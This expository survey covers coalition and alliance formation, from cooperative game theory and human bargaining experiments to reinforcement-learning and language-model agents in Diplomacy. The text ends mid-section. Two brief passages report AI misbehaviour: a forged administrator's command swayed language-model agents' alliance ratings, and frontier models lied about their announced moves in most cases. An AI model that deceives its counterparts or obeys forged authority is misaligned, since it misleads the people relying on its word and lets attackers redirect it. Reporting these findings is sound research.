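# Empirical studies of coalition and alliance formation by learning and language-model agents

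## Coalition games, the agents that play them, and what theory predicts

In coalition formation, some members of a group agree to act together and decide how to share what they obtain. Political parties form coalitions to govern, firms to bid jointly for a contract, and states to oppose a stronger neighbour. Game theorists have studied coalition formation since the 1940s, and economists later ran laboratory experiments on it with paid volunteers. Computer scientists now have artificial agents play the same games, using either programs that learn by trial and error or language models that read a description of the current state of the game and respond in text.

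In the basic experiment, three or more players compete for a prize that none of them can win alone. Each player has to find partners and agree with them on how to split the prize, and anyone left out usually gets nothing. The experimenter records who joined whom, how they divided the prize and, where the rules allow it, who broke a promise. The experiment needs at least three players because, with only two, neither could choose between partners or leave anyone out.

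Here, a coalition is any set of players who agree to act together and share what they obtain. An alliance is a coalition that nothing outside the game enforces, so its members can leave or betray it.

### Learners and language models

In independent reinforcement learning, an agent starts by acting roughly at random, receives a reward when the game ends, and shifts its behaviour towards the choices that earned more reward. It learns only from its own reward and treats the other players as part of its environment. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of five agents to bargain this way.

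An agent whose opponents keep fixed strategies can treat them as part of its environment and faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets out formally. This equivalence fails once the opponents are learning too. An offer that worked ten thousand games ago may fail now because the partner has changed. Agents that learn at the same time can cycle through strategies without settling, and then the split an experimenter measures depends partly on when training stopped.

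A language-model agent is a language model that receives the game state as text and returns messages and moves. The harness is the software and prompts that present the game to the model and carry out its moves. Harnesses differ in how much information they supply. The one in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) gives the model the board position, the current round's messages, a summary of a private diary, its goals, its relationships with the other players and a list of possible orders. The prompt in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) supplies less information, giving the model the phase of the game, the conversation with one other player, the latest orders and a snapshot of the board. It also tells the model to negotiate so that the other player makes moves that benefit the model's own position. An agent told to steer its partner will probably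 look calculating whatever the underlying model is like, so interpreting its behaviour requires knowing what the prompt said.

### Agreements with and without enforcement

In many bargaining games, once every invited player accepts a deal, the program distributes the agreed shares and the game ends. The agreement is binding, so the players do not need to trust each other. Cooperative game theory assumes that agreements are binding, for instance through contract law. Without such enforcement, an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it worthwhile to keep its word when the time comes. Two players may then face an alliance dilemma, in which both would gain by allying against a third, but each is tempted to defect or fears that the other will.

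In the board game Diplomacy, which Allan Calhamer created in 1954, players depend on alliances that the rules do not enforce. Seven players each command a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and the number a power holds sets how many armies and fleets it can maintain. A player with 18 centres wins, though the survivors may also agree to a draw. Before each move the players negotiate, privately if they like, then write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit, including one that belongs to a different power; fleets can also carry armies across water. All units are equally strong and there are no dice, so an attack on a defended region succeeds only with more support than the defender has, and a power without allies makes slow progress. Researchers distinguish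 press Diplomacy, in which players exchange messages, from no-press Diplomacy, in which they cannot, and support orders are the main way to signal goodwill. According to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), the messages are mostly talk about past and coming turns, alliance proposals, and gossip about third parties, with a little small talk.

Diplomacy is far too large to solve on paper, but in small bargaining games an experimenter can work out predictions before any agent plays.

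### Characteristic function, core and Shapley value

A coalition game starts from a characteristic function $v$, which gives the amount $v(C)$ that each possible coalition $C$ could obtain by itself, with $v(\emptyset)=0$. In a voting game, $v(C)$ is 1 if the coalition wins and 0 if it loses. A weighted voting game, written $[w_1,\dots,w_n;\,q]$, gives each player $i$ a weight $w_i$, and a coalition wins if its members' weights add up to at least the quota $q$. A minimal winning coalition is a winning coalition that would lose if any single member left.

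The core is the set of payoff splits that no group could improve on by breaking away. Write $x_i$ for player $i$'s payoff and $N$ for the set of all players. A split is in the core if

$$\sum_{i\in N} x_i = v(N) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i\in C} x_i \ge v(C)\ \text{ for every coalition } C.$$

The core can be empty, and for voting games there is a quick test. A veto player is one without whom no coalition wins. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, give the result as folklore: without a veto player the core is empty, and with one or more, the core consists of the splits that hand the whole prize to the veto players. The reasoning behind the first half takes two lines. If player $i$ has no veto, the others can win without it, so they must already be getting the full prize and $i$ gets nothing. If that holds for every player, everyone gets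 nothing, which contradicts the existence of a prize. (A weaker test of stability, the Nash-stable partition, considers only moves by single players.)

The Shapley value is a player's average marginal contribution. Imagine the players entering a room one at a time, in random order, and paying each one the amount by which it raises the value of the group already inside. Averaged over all $n!$ orders, player $i$ receives

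$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr].$$

In a voting game, the Shapley value of player $i$ is the fraction of arrival orders in which $i$ is pivotal, meaning that its arrival turns a losing group into a winning one. The argument that this division is fair rests on four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together: the shares add up to the whole prize, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

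The core and the Shapley value can differ widely even when both exist. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the glove market, two players each own a left glove, a third owns the only right glove, and a matched pair is worth 1. The core gives everything to the owner of the right glove, because the other two can always undercut each other. The Shapley value gives that owner 2/3 and each of the others 1/6. The core describes what a player can insist on, while the Shapley value describes what it contributes on average, and neither predicts how a particular game will end.

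### Three equal players

Take three players and a prize of 1 that any two of them can claim. For a split to lie in the core, each pair must receive at least 1:

$$x_1+x_2\ge 1,\qquad x_1+x_3\ge 1,\qquad x_2+x_3\ge 1.$$

Adding the three lines gives $2(x_1+x_2+x_3)\ge 3$, but the prize is only 1, so the left side is 2 and the core is empty. Whatever the split, some pair of players can do better by making a different deal. If A and B settle on halves, C can offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4. A, who now has nothing, can then offer C an even split, and this can continue indefinitely. The Shapley value still gives a division. A player is pivotal exactly when it arrives second, which happens in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3.

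A single game, though, need not end in thirds. Two players may share equally and shut out the other, for a split of 1/2, 1/2, 0. Or one of them may exploit its position, and the standard account of how is a bargaining model that Baron and Ferejohn published in 1989. A random draw picks one player to propose a split, and the players vote on it at once. If a majority accepts, the game ends; if not, there is another draw. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, solve the three-player case. They look for a stationary equilibrium, one in which a player does the same thing whenever it faces the same situation:

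1. Before the draw all players are alike and no part of the prize goes to waste, so each can expect 1/3.
2. A player who votes a proposal down returns to that position. It will therefore accept 1/3 now, and nothing less.
3. The proposer needs one vote besides its own. It pays one player 1/3, gives the other nothing and keeps 2/3.

Theory predicts that the proposer keeps 2/3 of the prize, one responder gets 1/3, and the other gets nothing. The prize does not shrink after a rejection, so the responder accepts 1/3 only because it risks being excluded from a later coalition. If each rejection instead multiplies the prize by a discount factor $\delta$, a responder accepts $\delta/3$ and the proposer keeps $1-\delta/3$, or 5/6 when $\delta=0.5$.

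Average payoffs can match the Shapley value even when every game leaves someone with nothing. Suppose three agents play this game a thousand times, and each is drawn as proposer equally often. Each averages 1/3 if they always split equally, but also if two of them take half each and the excluded player varies at random, if they split 2/3, 1/3 and 0 with rotating roles, or if the proposer takes everything. A paper that reports only averages therefore has not shown that its agents share fairly. It should also report the proposer's share and the number of players who received nothing in each game.

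Partner choice also needs careful interpretation. The equilibrium determines how much the proposer offers but not which partner it chooses, as long as everyone receives invitations equally often. For example, A may always choose B, B always C, and C always A. An observer who saw only A's proposals would mistake A's indifference between B and C for loyalty to B.

### The protocol changes the answer

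The characteristic function leaves out the protocol, which is the set of rules on who may propose, in what order, and what follows a rejection. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice, Bob and Carol divide a dollar by majority vote in at most three rounds, and everyone knows that Alice proposes first, Bob second and Carol third. If all three proposals fail, each receives a fallback payoff, the amount a party gets when there is no agreement. Suppose Alice's is 0.2 and Bob's is 0.3. The way to solve such a game is to start from the last round. In round three Carol needs one vote, so she buys Alice's for 0.2 because it is cheaper than Bob's, and keeps 0.8. In round two Bob foresees this and also buys Alice's vote for 0.2, since Carol would demand at least the 0.8 she expects in round three, and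 Carol gets nothing. So in round one Carol has nothing to lose by accepting any offer, and Alice proposes to keep the whole dollar.

The majority rule is the same as before and the predicted split has moved from 2/3, 1/3, 0 to 1, 0, 0. (Rotate the agents through the three seats and the averages return to 1/3 once more.)

The rules on amendments also affect how quickly players agree. Under Baron and Ferejohn's closed rule, each proposal goes straight to a vote, whereas under an open rule another player may first replace it with their own. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, show that the open rule typically causes delay where the closed rule produces immediate agreement, because the proposer does not know who will get the chance to amend and would have to give away too much to satisfy everybody. They also note that the literature relies on stationary equilibria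 because bargaining games with more than two players have a great many equilibria, and without some such restriction the theory would allow almost any split.

Even stationarity does not always leave a single answer. Evdokimov (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, treats the general random-proposer model, in which different coalitions may produce prizes of different sizes. Let $p_i$ be the probability that player $i$ becomes proposer, $\delta_i$ its discount factor and $v_i$ here its expected payoff, which is also the price of its vote. Then, leaving aside the possibility that a proposer passes,

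$$v_i=\delta_i\,p_i\,S_i+\delta_i\,m_i\,v_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the most that $i$ can have left over as proposer after paying every member of its coalition, itself included, their price, and $m_i$ is the probability that the coalition that forms contains $i$. With three equal players and a prize of 1 this reproduces the price of $\delta/3$. But Evdokimov constructs three-player games with more than one set of stationary payoffs, in one case even though larger coalitions always produce more and nobody ever delays. The trouble does not arise when every winning coalition divides the same fixed prize. An experimenter who lets the prize vary with the coalition should check for it before announcing what theory predicts.

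### Five players with unequal weights

Bachrach and colleagues illustrate their reinforcement-learning study with a game in which five players have weights 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and the quota is 15. Four pairs reach the quota: 6 with 9, 7 with 8, 7 with 9, and 8 with 9. Any three players also reach it, since the three lightest have a combined weight of 18.

The player with weight 6 has a Shapley value of 9/60, because it is pivotal in 18 of the $5!=120$ orders of arrival. It is pivotal in second place only if the player with weight 9 came first, and the other three players can then follow in $3!=6$ orders. It is pivotal in third place if the two players before it form a losing pair, which can be 5 with 7, 5 with 8, or 5 with 9. Each pair can arrive in two orders, and so can the remaining two players, so each pair accounts for 4 orders and all three for 12. It is never pivotal in fourth or fifth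 place, because the first three players have already won.

The other values come from the same count, which adds 6 orders for each partner with whom the player forms a winning pair and 4 for each losing pair that the player makes winning by joining.

| Weight | Winning partners | Losing pairs completed | Shapley value | Share by weight | Random-proposer equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 4/60 (7%) | 14% | 11% |
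| 6 | 1 | 3 | 9/60 (15%) | 17% | 22% |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 14/60 (23%) | 20% | 22% |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 14/60 (23%) | 23% | 22% |
| 9 | 3 | 5 | 19/60 (32%) | 26% | 22% |

No player has a veto. Whoever leaves, the remaining four weigh at least 26, well above the quota, and so the core is empty.

Unlike the three-player game, this board has two winning pairs that do not overlap, 6 with 9 and 7 with 8. In the vocabulary of *The topology of simple games* (2025), the game is not proper, because a winning coalition and the set of everyone outside it can both win. The rules must therefore state whether the first coalition to agree takes the only prize, which is the usual choice, or whether each winning coalition collects one. With a prize for each, the two pairs can form side by side and all four members take 1/2. Every winning coalition contains at least two of those four, who already have 1 between them,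 so no group can do better by regrouping. The game then has a stable outcome, in which the player with weight 5 gets nothing.

The last column of the table applies Baron and Ferejohn's logic to the single-prize version, with equal chances to propose and no discounting. Suppose the four heavier players all have the same price $x$. Each of them can win with one partner, so as proposer it pays $x$ and keeps $1-x$. The player with weight 5 needs two partners and keeps $1-2x$. Nobody ever invites it, since it cannot replace a partner, and its expected payoff is just its one-in-five chance to propose, $(1-2x)/5$. All payoffs sum to 1:

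$$4x+\frac{1-2x}{5}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\tfrac{2}{9},$$

and the lightest player expects 1/9. To confirm that the four prices can really be equal, let 6 and 9 always invite each other, let 7 and 8 do the same, and let 5 invite one of these pairs at random. Each heavier player then proposes in a fifth of the games and receives an invitation in three tenths of them, for an expected payoff of $\tfrac15\cdot\tfrac79+\tfrac{3}{10}\cdot\tfrac29=\tfrac29$. Here again the equilibrium contains two inseparable couples, and no attachment whatever.

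The gap between an equilibrium and the Shapley value can also depend on how long the players may bargain. Bachrach and colleagues used backward induction to solve a game with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, a quota of 1 and a prize of 20 indivisible units. For ten rounds, they report 0.315 of the prize for each large player and 0.124 for each small one, close to the Shapley values of 0.3 and 0.133. In a single-round game, however, everyone accepts one unit rather than nothing, so any proposer can win with two partners and keep 18. Both large players belong to every smallest winning coalition, so each expects $18/5+4/5=4.4$ units, or 22% of the prize, while each small player expects nearly 19%.

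### Where rival predictions part

A game can test a theory only where rival theories predict something different. On the board of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the Shapley values and the weights correlate at 0.97, so agents that had learned only that heavier players get more would still seem to fit the Shapley value closely. The lightest player's average share best distinguishes the two explanations, because it should be 7% under the Shapley value and twice that if payoffs are proportional to weight. The heaviest player's share best distinguishes the Shapley value, which predicts 32%, from the random-proposer equilibrium, which predicts 22%.

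Frechette and colleagues designed their experiment to make this kind of comparison between Baron and Ferejohn's model and Gamson's Law, a 1961 proposal that coalition partners divide the prize in proportion to the votes each brings, and that players seek the winning coalition with the fewest votes. With three blocks of 33 votes, Baron and Ferejohn predict that the proposer keeps 2/3 of the prize, while Gamson's Law predicts 1/2. With blocks of 45, 45 and 9 votes, any two blocks still form a majority, so Baron and Ferejohn's prediction remains 2/3 no matter who proposes. Under Gamson's Law, a large block now joins the small one and takes 5/6.

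Who gets into the coalition is a less reliable guide than the shares. If each block has the same chance to propose, Baron and Ferejohn's model puts the small block in two thirds of the winning coalitions and Gamson's Law puts it in all of them, a gap that an experiment can detect. But if the chance to propose is proportional to votes, the small block rarely proposes and has to make up for it through invitations. Its expected payoff must still be 1/3, and it proposes with probability 1/11, so the probability $r$ that a large block invites it solves

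$$\tfrac{1}{11}\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac{10}{11}\cdot r\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac13,$$

which gives $r=0.9$. The small block then sits in 91% of winning coalitions under one theory and 100% under the other, and a few dozen games will not tell them apart. The discount factor offers a cleaner lever. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 should raise the proposer's share from 2/3 to 5/6 if Baron and Ferejohn are right, and Gamson's Law predicts no change at all.

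## How people bargain over coalitions in the laboratory

*Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, Agranov's 2020 survey, reports that Baron and Ferejohn's model fitted the data better than Gamson's Law, though not perfectly, in a comparison by Frechette and colleagues. This is typical of coalition experiments, where people tend to move in the direction theory predicts but stop well short of the predicted outcome, often because proposers give away more than the equilibrium requires. So if artificial proposers keep half the prize when the equilibrium share is two thirds, they may only be behaving as people do. An experimenter needs to know how people behave under the same rules before deciding what is odd about the agents' behavior.

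Laboratory experiments on coalition bargaining are nearly as old as the theory. Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering reported in 1954 that coalition partners tended to split their winnings evenly. In 1957 Vinacke and Arkoff gave three players unequal strengths and found that the two weaker ones often united against the strongest, a pattern later writers called "strength is weakness".

In *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, Baranski and Morton (2021) analysed the data from every majority-rule experiment on Baron and Ferejohn's game through 2018. Minimal winning coalitions are the most common outcome, proposers demand more than the others get, and most groups agree without delay. Experience and communication both bring play closer to the stationary equilibrium. But people do not play stationary strategies, since after a failed proposal they retaliate against the proposer and those who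 supported it. A proposer who expects this has a reason to ask for less.

### How often people form minimal winning coalitions

The share of negotiations that end in a minimal winning coalition varies a great deal with the rules and the players. Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022), in *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, put 432 students in Valencia into groups of five or seven and sorted each group into parties with one vote per member. One member of each party bargained over how to divide 100 points and could make, withdraw and accept offers in real time. The party's members then shared its points equally. In the baseline, 73% of negotiations ended in a minimal winning coalition that left nothing for outsiders. The rate was about 50% in the first of ten games and rose to about 80%.

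Agranov and colleagues tested games like that of Alice, Bob and Carol on students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of California at Irvine, counting only the later games of each session. They called an offer minimal winning if it gave exactly one other player at least 5% of the prize. In a game with a single round, 86% of offers at Caltech and 68% at Irvine were minimal winning. With three rounds and the next proposer announced in advance, the rates fell to 77% and 52% for proposers who would not propose in the next round. In the version closest to Baron and Ferejohn's model, where nobody knew who would propose next, only 36% of offers at Irvine were minimal winning.

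An experimenter who finds that half of the agents' coalitions include an unnecessary member is therefore still within the human range.

### How much proposers keep

With $n$ players, a majority of $q$ votes and a discount factor $\delta$, the stationary equilibrium leaves the proposer with

$$1-(q-1)\frac{\delta}{n},$$

or 60% in a five-member committee without discounting. In the experiments that Agranov's survey covers, proposers do get more than their partners but much less than the formula gives, even after many games. At Irvine, first proposers whose offers passed kept between 41% and 44% of the prize in the three-round games. The prediction was 67% when the next proposer was unknown and 100% when everyone knew the next proposer in advance. Kamm and Siegenthaler's rules gave nobody a special right to propose, yet the party whose offer won acceptance still earned 5.65 points more than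 those who accepted it, after allowing for the shares that theory predicted.

Proposers could keep a low share because they are generous, because they reason poorly, or because they correctly believe that others would refuse a harsher offer. Agranov and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by calculating which offer would have earned the proposer the most, given how people actually voted. In the longer games, voters cared about inequality as well as their own share, and proposers' offers to a single weak partner were close to optimal. Researchers with a log of agents' votes can run the same calculation, and should do so before claiming that the proposers were generous.

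Talking before a proposal raises the proposer's share under majority rule and lowers it under unanimity. In experiments by Agranov and Tergiman, described in Agranov's survey, members of five-person committees could send messages before the proposal. Under majority rule, members wrote privately to the proposer and competed by offering to accept less. Proposers then kept significantly more, and delays almost disappeared. Under unanimity, where nobody has to compete for a place in the coalition, most messages were public and concerned fairness, and the splits became more equal.

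### Equal, proportional and Shapley splits

Agranov and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment and supported it with a small model. They designed the one-round and two-round games to be roughly the three-round game with its last rounds already solved, so a player who reasons backwards should take 95% to 100% of the prize in all three. In the two-round version, the two players who would propose had fallback payoffs of 5% each, and the remaining player had 90%. Despite the larger fallback, the remaining player is as weak as Carol was, because the second proposer could win the first proposer's vote with a smaller share of the prize. Among offers to a single partner, 12% at Caltech and nearly two thirds at Irvine went to the wrong person.

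Equal splits became much more common as the games grew longer. The share of accepted first offers that divided the prize equally among the coalition's two or three members rose from 22% in the one-round game to 52% in the three-round game at Caltech, and from 13% to 81% at Irvine. A fixed taste for fairness would not produce this rise, because the people and the prize were much the same and only the difficulty of the reasoning changed.

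The model explains how a selfish proposer could arrive at an equal split. Suppose a proposer has no idea what a partner will accept, and treats every threshold from 0 to $\bar\tau$ as equally likely, with $\bar\tau\ge\tfrac12$. If the partner refuses, the proposer expects to receive $d$. An offer of $x$ is then worth

$$\frac{x}{\bar\tau}(1-x)+\Bigl(1-\frac{x}{\bar\tau}\Bigr)d,$$

which is largest at $x=(1-d)/2$. A proposer who expects nothing after a refusal offers exactly half, and one who expects 20% offers 40%. Including everybody is also less costly than it looks. If the two thresholds are independent and spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, and $d=0$, an equal offer to one partner is worth 0.25 on average and an equal three-way offer 0.185, a much smaller gap than that between a half and a third. Equal splits among agents are consequently weak evidence of a norm of fairness. They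 may only show that the agents cannot predict one another.

Kamm and Siegenthaler's experiment distinguishes equal division between parties from equal division between votes. In their three-party game, the parties have 1, 2 and 2 votes, and any two of them win. A split according to pivotality, meaning a party's usefulness in forming different majorities, gives each partner 50 points. A split in proportion to votes gives the 1-vote party 33 points and a 2-vote partner 67. In the baseline, the proposers' shares were best described by a weight of 0.54 on the pivotal split and 0.38 on the proportional one, but the difference between the weights was not statistically significant.

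In another version, parties could commit to a coalition during the first minute, before anyone could accept a division of the points. Coalition commitments then accounted for 88% of agreements, minimal winning coalitions rose to 91%, and the weights became 0.19 on pivotality and 0.69 on proportionality. A small party that commits to a coalition gives up the threat of leaving for a better offer in exchange for safety from being left out. Small parties that committed early received 7.6 points more than the average return from waiting, while those that waited and got into the winning coalition received 12.5 points more than that average. When commitments to a coalition and to a division became available at the same time, few parties used the coalition commitment and the shares hardly changed.

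*Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021) provides the cleanest test of the Shapley value, using a four-player game. One strong player has 7 or 9 votes, and three weak players have 4 each. The strong player can win with any one partner, and the three weak players can win together, so the Shapley values are 1/2 for the strong player and 1/6 for each weak player in both versions. When players proposed a coalition and a binding split of the prize at the same time, the strong player averaged 57% of the prize with 7 votes and 64% with 9, somewhat above the Shapley value.

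Hardly any game looked like that average. Usually the strong player formed a pair with one other player and took about two thirds, while two weak players got nothing. The split within the pair does not distinguish between the rival theories either. The strong player took 66% of it with 7 votes and 68% with 9, while pivotality predicts 67% in both cases and proportionality predicts 64% and 69%.

John Nash (2008), in *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games*, modelled cooperation through acts of acceptance, in which one player takes another as its agent. Four years later Nagel, Nash and colleagues tested the idea on people in *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games*. Three players of unequal strength met repeatedly, and a player could hand its power to another, who then divided the coalition's payoff. Mash, Fairstein and colleagues (2020),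 in *Human-computer Coalition Formation in Weighted Voting Games*, summarise the findings in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Payments resembled or correlated with the Shapley values in over 60% of cases, yet equal division described over 80% of instances. Both could hold if strong players took larger shares in single rounds and the differences evened out over the whole sequence. Researchers who compare agents with these human results have to decide whether to count rounds or groups.

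### When more votes hurt

Ke and colleagues designed their game to test whether a player can be too strong. They recruited 240 people in Wuhan, who each played 15 rounds in groups that the computer reshuffled every round. In addition to the version with binding splits, they ran one in which players first chose a coalition and then divided the prize within it. A division needed more than two thirds of the coalition's votes to pass. In a two-player coalition, a strong player with 7 votes has 64% of the votes and needs its partner's consent, while one with 9 votes has 69% and can keep the whole prize.

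In the table, payoffs are average shares of the prize, including games in which the player got nothing.

| When players settled the split | Strong player's votes | Strong player in winning coalition | Strong player's payoff | Each weak player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the coalition | 7 | 86% | 57% | 14% |
| With the coalition | 9 | 95% | 64% | 12% |
| Afterwards | 7 | 93% | 47% | 17% |
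| Afterwards | 9 | 49% | 32% | 22% |
| Afterwards, with messages | 7 | 91% | 56% | 14% |
| Afterwards, with messages | 9 | 40% | 26% | 24% |

Giving the strong player nine votes instead of seven made no significant difference when the split was binding. When the split was decided after the coalition formed, the extra votes cut the strong player's chance of joining the winning coalition nearly in half, and 51% of the coalitions that formed consisted of the three weak players. The weak players had reason to be cautious, but less than theory suggests. A weak player who joined the nine-vote player received 26% of the prize on average, because the strong player offered nothing in only 43% of such pairs, while each member of an all-weak coalition got a third. The nine-vote player still earned more than a weak player, but less than a strong player with seven votes.

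Letting players send messages while they chose a coalition did not undo the damage. Among nine-vote players who got into a winning coalition, 56% of the splits they announced were more generous than the ones they later proposed. On average, they asked for 49% of the prize in their messages and 70% in their later proposals. Only 3% of the weak players' announcements in the same games were misleading in this way.

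The triads of the 1950s involve a different mechanism. With weights of 4, 3 and 2 and a quota of 5, any two players can win, so the strongest has no more real bargaining power than the others and need not be dangerous to its partner. The two weakest may unite simply because people expect a partner with more votes to claim a larger share, which is the reasoning behind Gamson's Law. Making the split binding removed the strong player's disadvantage in the Wuhan experiment, but it might not remove a disadvantage caused by the expectation of proportional shares.

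### People and computer agents in the same game

Mash and colleagues put computer agents into weighted voting games with people. Five players had weights between 1 and 9, and a coalition needed a total weight of 10 to win 100 points. A randomly drawn player proposed a coalition and a split, which took effect only if everyone invited accepted. If anyone refused, the program drew another proposer, for at most three rounds. The researchers first collected 343 proposals from 111 students, then trained a statistical model to predict whether a person would accept an offer. Its inputs were the shares and weights of the proposer and the responder, plus a measure of each one's voting power.

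They tried several measures besides the Shapley value. The Banzhaf index is the fraction of all possible groups of the other players that a player would turn from losing to winning. The Deegan-Packel index considers only minimal winning coalitions, treats each as equally likely and divides its prize equally. With weights of 8, 2 and 3 and a quota of 10, the three players get:

- 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 under the Shapley value,
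- 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 under the Banzhaf index, and
- 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 under the Deegan-Packel index.

Mash and colleagues also extended the Deegan-Packel index by fixing who proposes, requiring that player to be in the coalition, and dividing the prize among members in proportion to their weights. If the player with weight 2 proposes, the values are 1/5 for that player, 4/5 for the player with weight 8, and 0 for the third player.

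The choice of index barely affected the predictions. Predictions using the extended Deegan-Packel index scored 0.721, compared with 0.719 for the Shapley value and 0.717 for the Banzhaf index, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking of offers scores 1. The standard deviation between test samples was about 0.09. The published comparison has no model that uses only shares and weights, so it is unclear whether including a power index improved the predictions.

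Each agent then chose the proposal that maximised its own share multiplied by the predicted chance that everybody would accept. In 594 games, each with one agent and four people, the agents using the extended Deegan-Packel index and the Shapley value earned significantly more as proposers than people had earned when playing one another, but the Banzhaf agent did not. These comparisons rest on the 84, 44 and 57 games in which the respective agents proposed. People playing one another had asked for 39 points on average, formed a coalition 71% of the time and earned 28 points on average. They lost money partly by including unneeded players in 23% of their coalitions, and partly by offering stronger responders no more than weaker ones.

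An agent that played the game's equilibrium did far worse. It played with a separate pool of eight students, who knew there would be at most three rounds. It made 28 proposals, asked for 56 points on average and formed a coalition only 21% of the time. It earned 10.7 points per proposal, compared with 22.2 for the human proposers, and every offer it made after the first round failed. The sample is small, but the reason for the failure is clear enough. The strategy relies on responders accepting any offer that matches what they could expect from continuing, and many people refuse such offers. In the larger experiment, 35% of people turned down offers of 20 points or less. A strategy that works well against other equilibrium players can therefore do poorly against people, and reinforcement learners trained only against copies of themselves may have the same weakness.

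### Choosing a human baseline

The safest baseline is a new group of people playing the agents' own game, as researchers have done with people and language models in a chip-trading game. *The Online Coalition Game* is one tool for running interactive coalition experiments over the internet. Where only published data are available, the experimenter should match the protocol first. The results from Wuhan and Valencia show that settling the split before or after the coalition forms can reverse who wins. Miller and Vanberg (2015), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that first proposals fail more often in larger groups and under unanimity. Even strategically equivalent protocols can produce different behavior. Agranov's survey reports that Breitmoser and Tan compared an open-ended game with a one-round game that paid players their expected continuation payoffs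 if they failed to agree. People played the two quite differently, although the games are identical for players who care only about money.

Comparisons between people and agents also need to account for repetition. Trained learners have usually played far more games than any human subject, so they are better compared with people in the last rounds of an experiment than in the first. A language model that starts every game with no memory of earlier ones is closer to a newcomer, although its training data may describe the game. The experiments in Wuhan, Valencia and California reshuffled the groups to prevent long-running favours and grudges. Agents that train in a fixed group can develop both, so data from people who met repeatedly would be a fairer comparison for them.

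Stakes are harder to match, because an agent's reward can't be converted into money. At a minimum, the people should be bargaining for themselves. Mash and colleagues cite a study by d'Eon, Larson and Law in which online workers divided rewards among fictional characters. It found a bias towards equal division, but the workers had nothing to gain from an unequal split. Even when the stakes are real, they are often small. In *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation*, 242 online triads played a game with weights of 4, 3 and 2, and each person earned a guaranteed £2.50 plus up to £2.50 more.

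If the agents can talk, the human players should be able to talk too, with the same choice between public and private messages. The labels that players see should also match. Tremewan (2010), in *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*, sorted people into two groups by their taste in paintings, then had three players at a time divide money by majority vote. When two players came from one group and the third from the other, the third earned significantly less, mainly because the other two more often split the money between themselves. Team names or model names shown to the agents could have a similar effect, which a baseline of anonymous players would not reveal.

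## Deciding when an alliance exists and how stable it is

When agreements are binding, experimenters can read which coalitions exist from the program that enforces them. Otherwise, they have to infer alliances from what players say, how they move or vote, which promises they keep and how they share what they win, and each of these kinds of evidence is incomplete.

### Evidence of an alliance

Stated agreement is the easiest evidence of an alliance to collect. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, each agent rates every other power on a five-step scale from Enemy to Ally and updates the ratings after each round of negotiation. In one experiment, every other power initially regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one negotiation phase to change that. A forged administrator's command shifted the ratings more than twice as far as the most successful ordinary appeal. The runs stopped before anyone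 moved, so the experiment did not test whether the other powers would have supported Turkey's armies. Words and actions can differ widely. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), four frontier models lied about their publicly announced moves at average rates of 54% to 68%.

Coordinated moves are harder to fake. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) studied 249 online Diplomacy games between people and used support orders to identify friendships. A stable friendship needed at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts of support, spread over at least three seasons and never more than five seasons apart. A betrayal was a stable friendship that ended with at least two hostile acts. The friendship definition overlooks allies who help each other only by leaving a shared border undefended. Some moves are also ambiguous, since two allies may deliberately send units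 into the same empty region so that both bounce back and it stays empty. The study did not count such collisions as hostile.

Players' votes can match without an alliance. Two players who independently vote yes 90% of the time will agree in 82% of votes. If a proposal leaves two players with nothing, both will reject it out of self-interest. The useful measure is how much more often two players agree than their separate voting habits and interests would predict.

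Counting kept promises has a similar problem. A player can promise what it was going to do anyway, so the experimenter needs to know how often it makes the same move without a promise. Shared payoffs show that a coalition formed in one game, but not that its members would choose each other again. Even players who pair repeatedly can be indifferent between partners, as in the equilibrium where A always invites B.

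It is safest to require both a stated agreement and a matching action, and to fix the thresholds before running any games.

### Finding agreements in messages

In *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to detect alliances from the messages of human Diplomacy players. They defined an agreement as one unit from each of two players and the order each unit is to carry out. A coalition is a set of agreements that the players honour. One player can have agreements with several others at once, including players who are fighting each other.

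To detect agreements between two players, the method first uses GPT-4o to list the places they mention in their conversation. A smaller language model, taken from Meta's Diplomacy agent Cicero, then predicts each unit's next move with and without the conversation. If the prediction changes and the move involves a place the players discussed, a classifier decides whether they reached an agreement.

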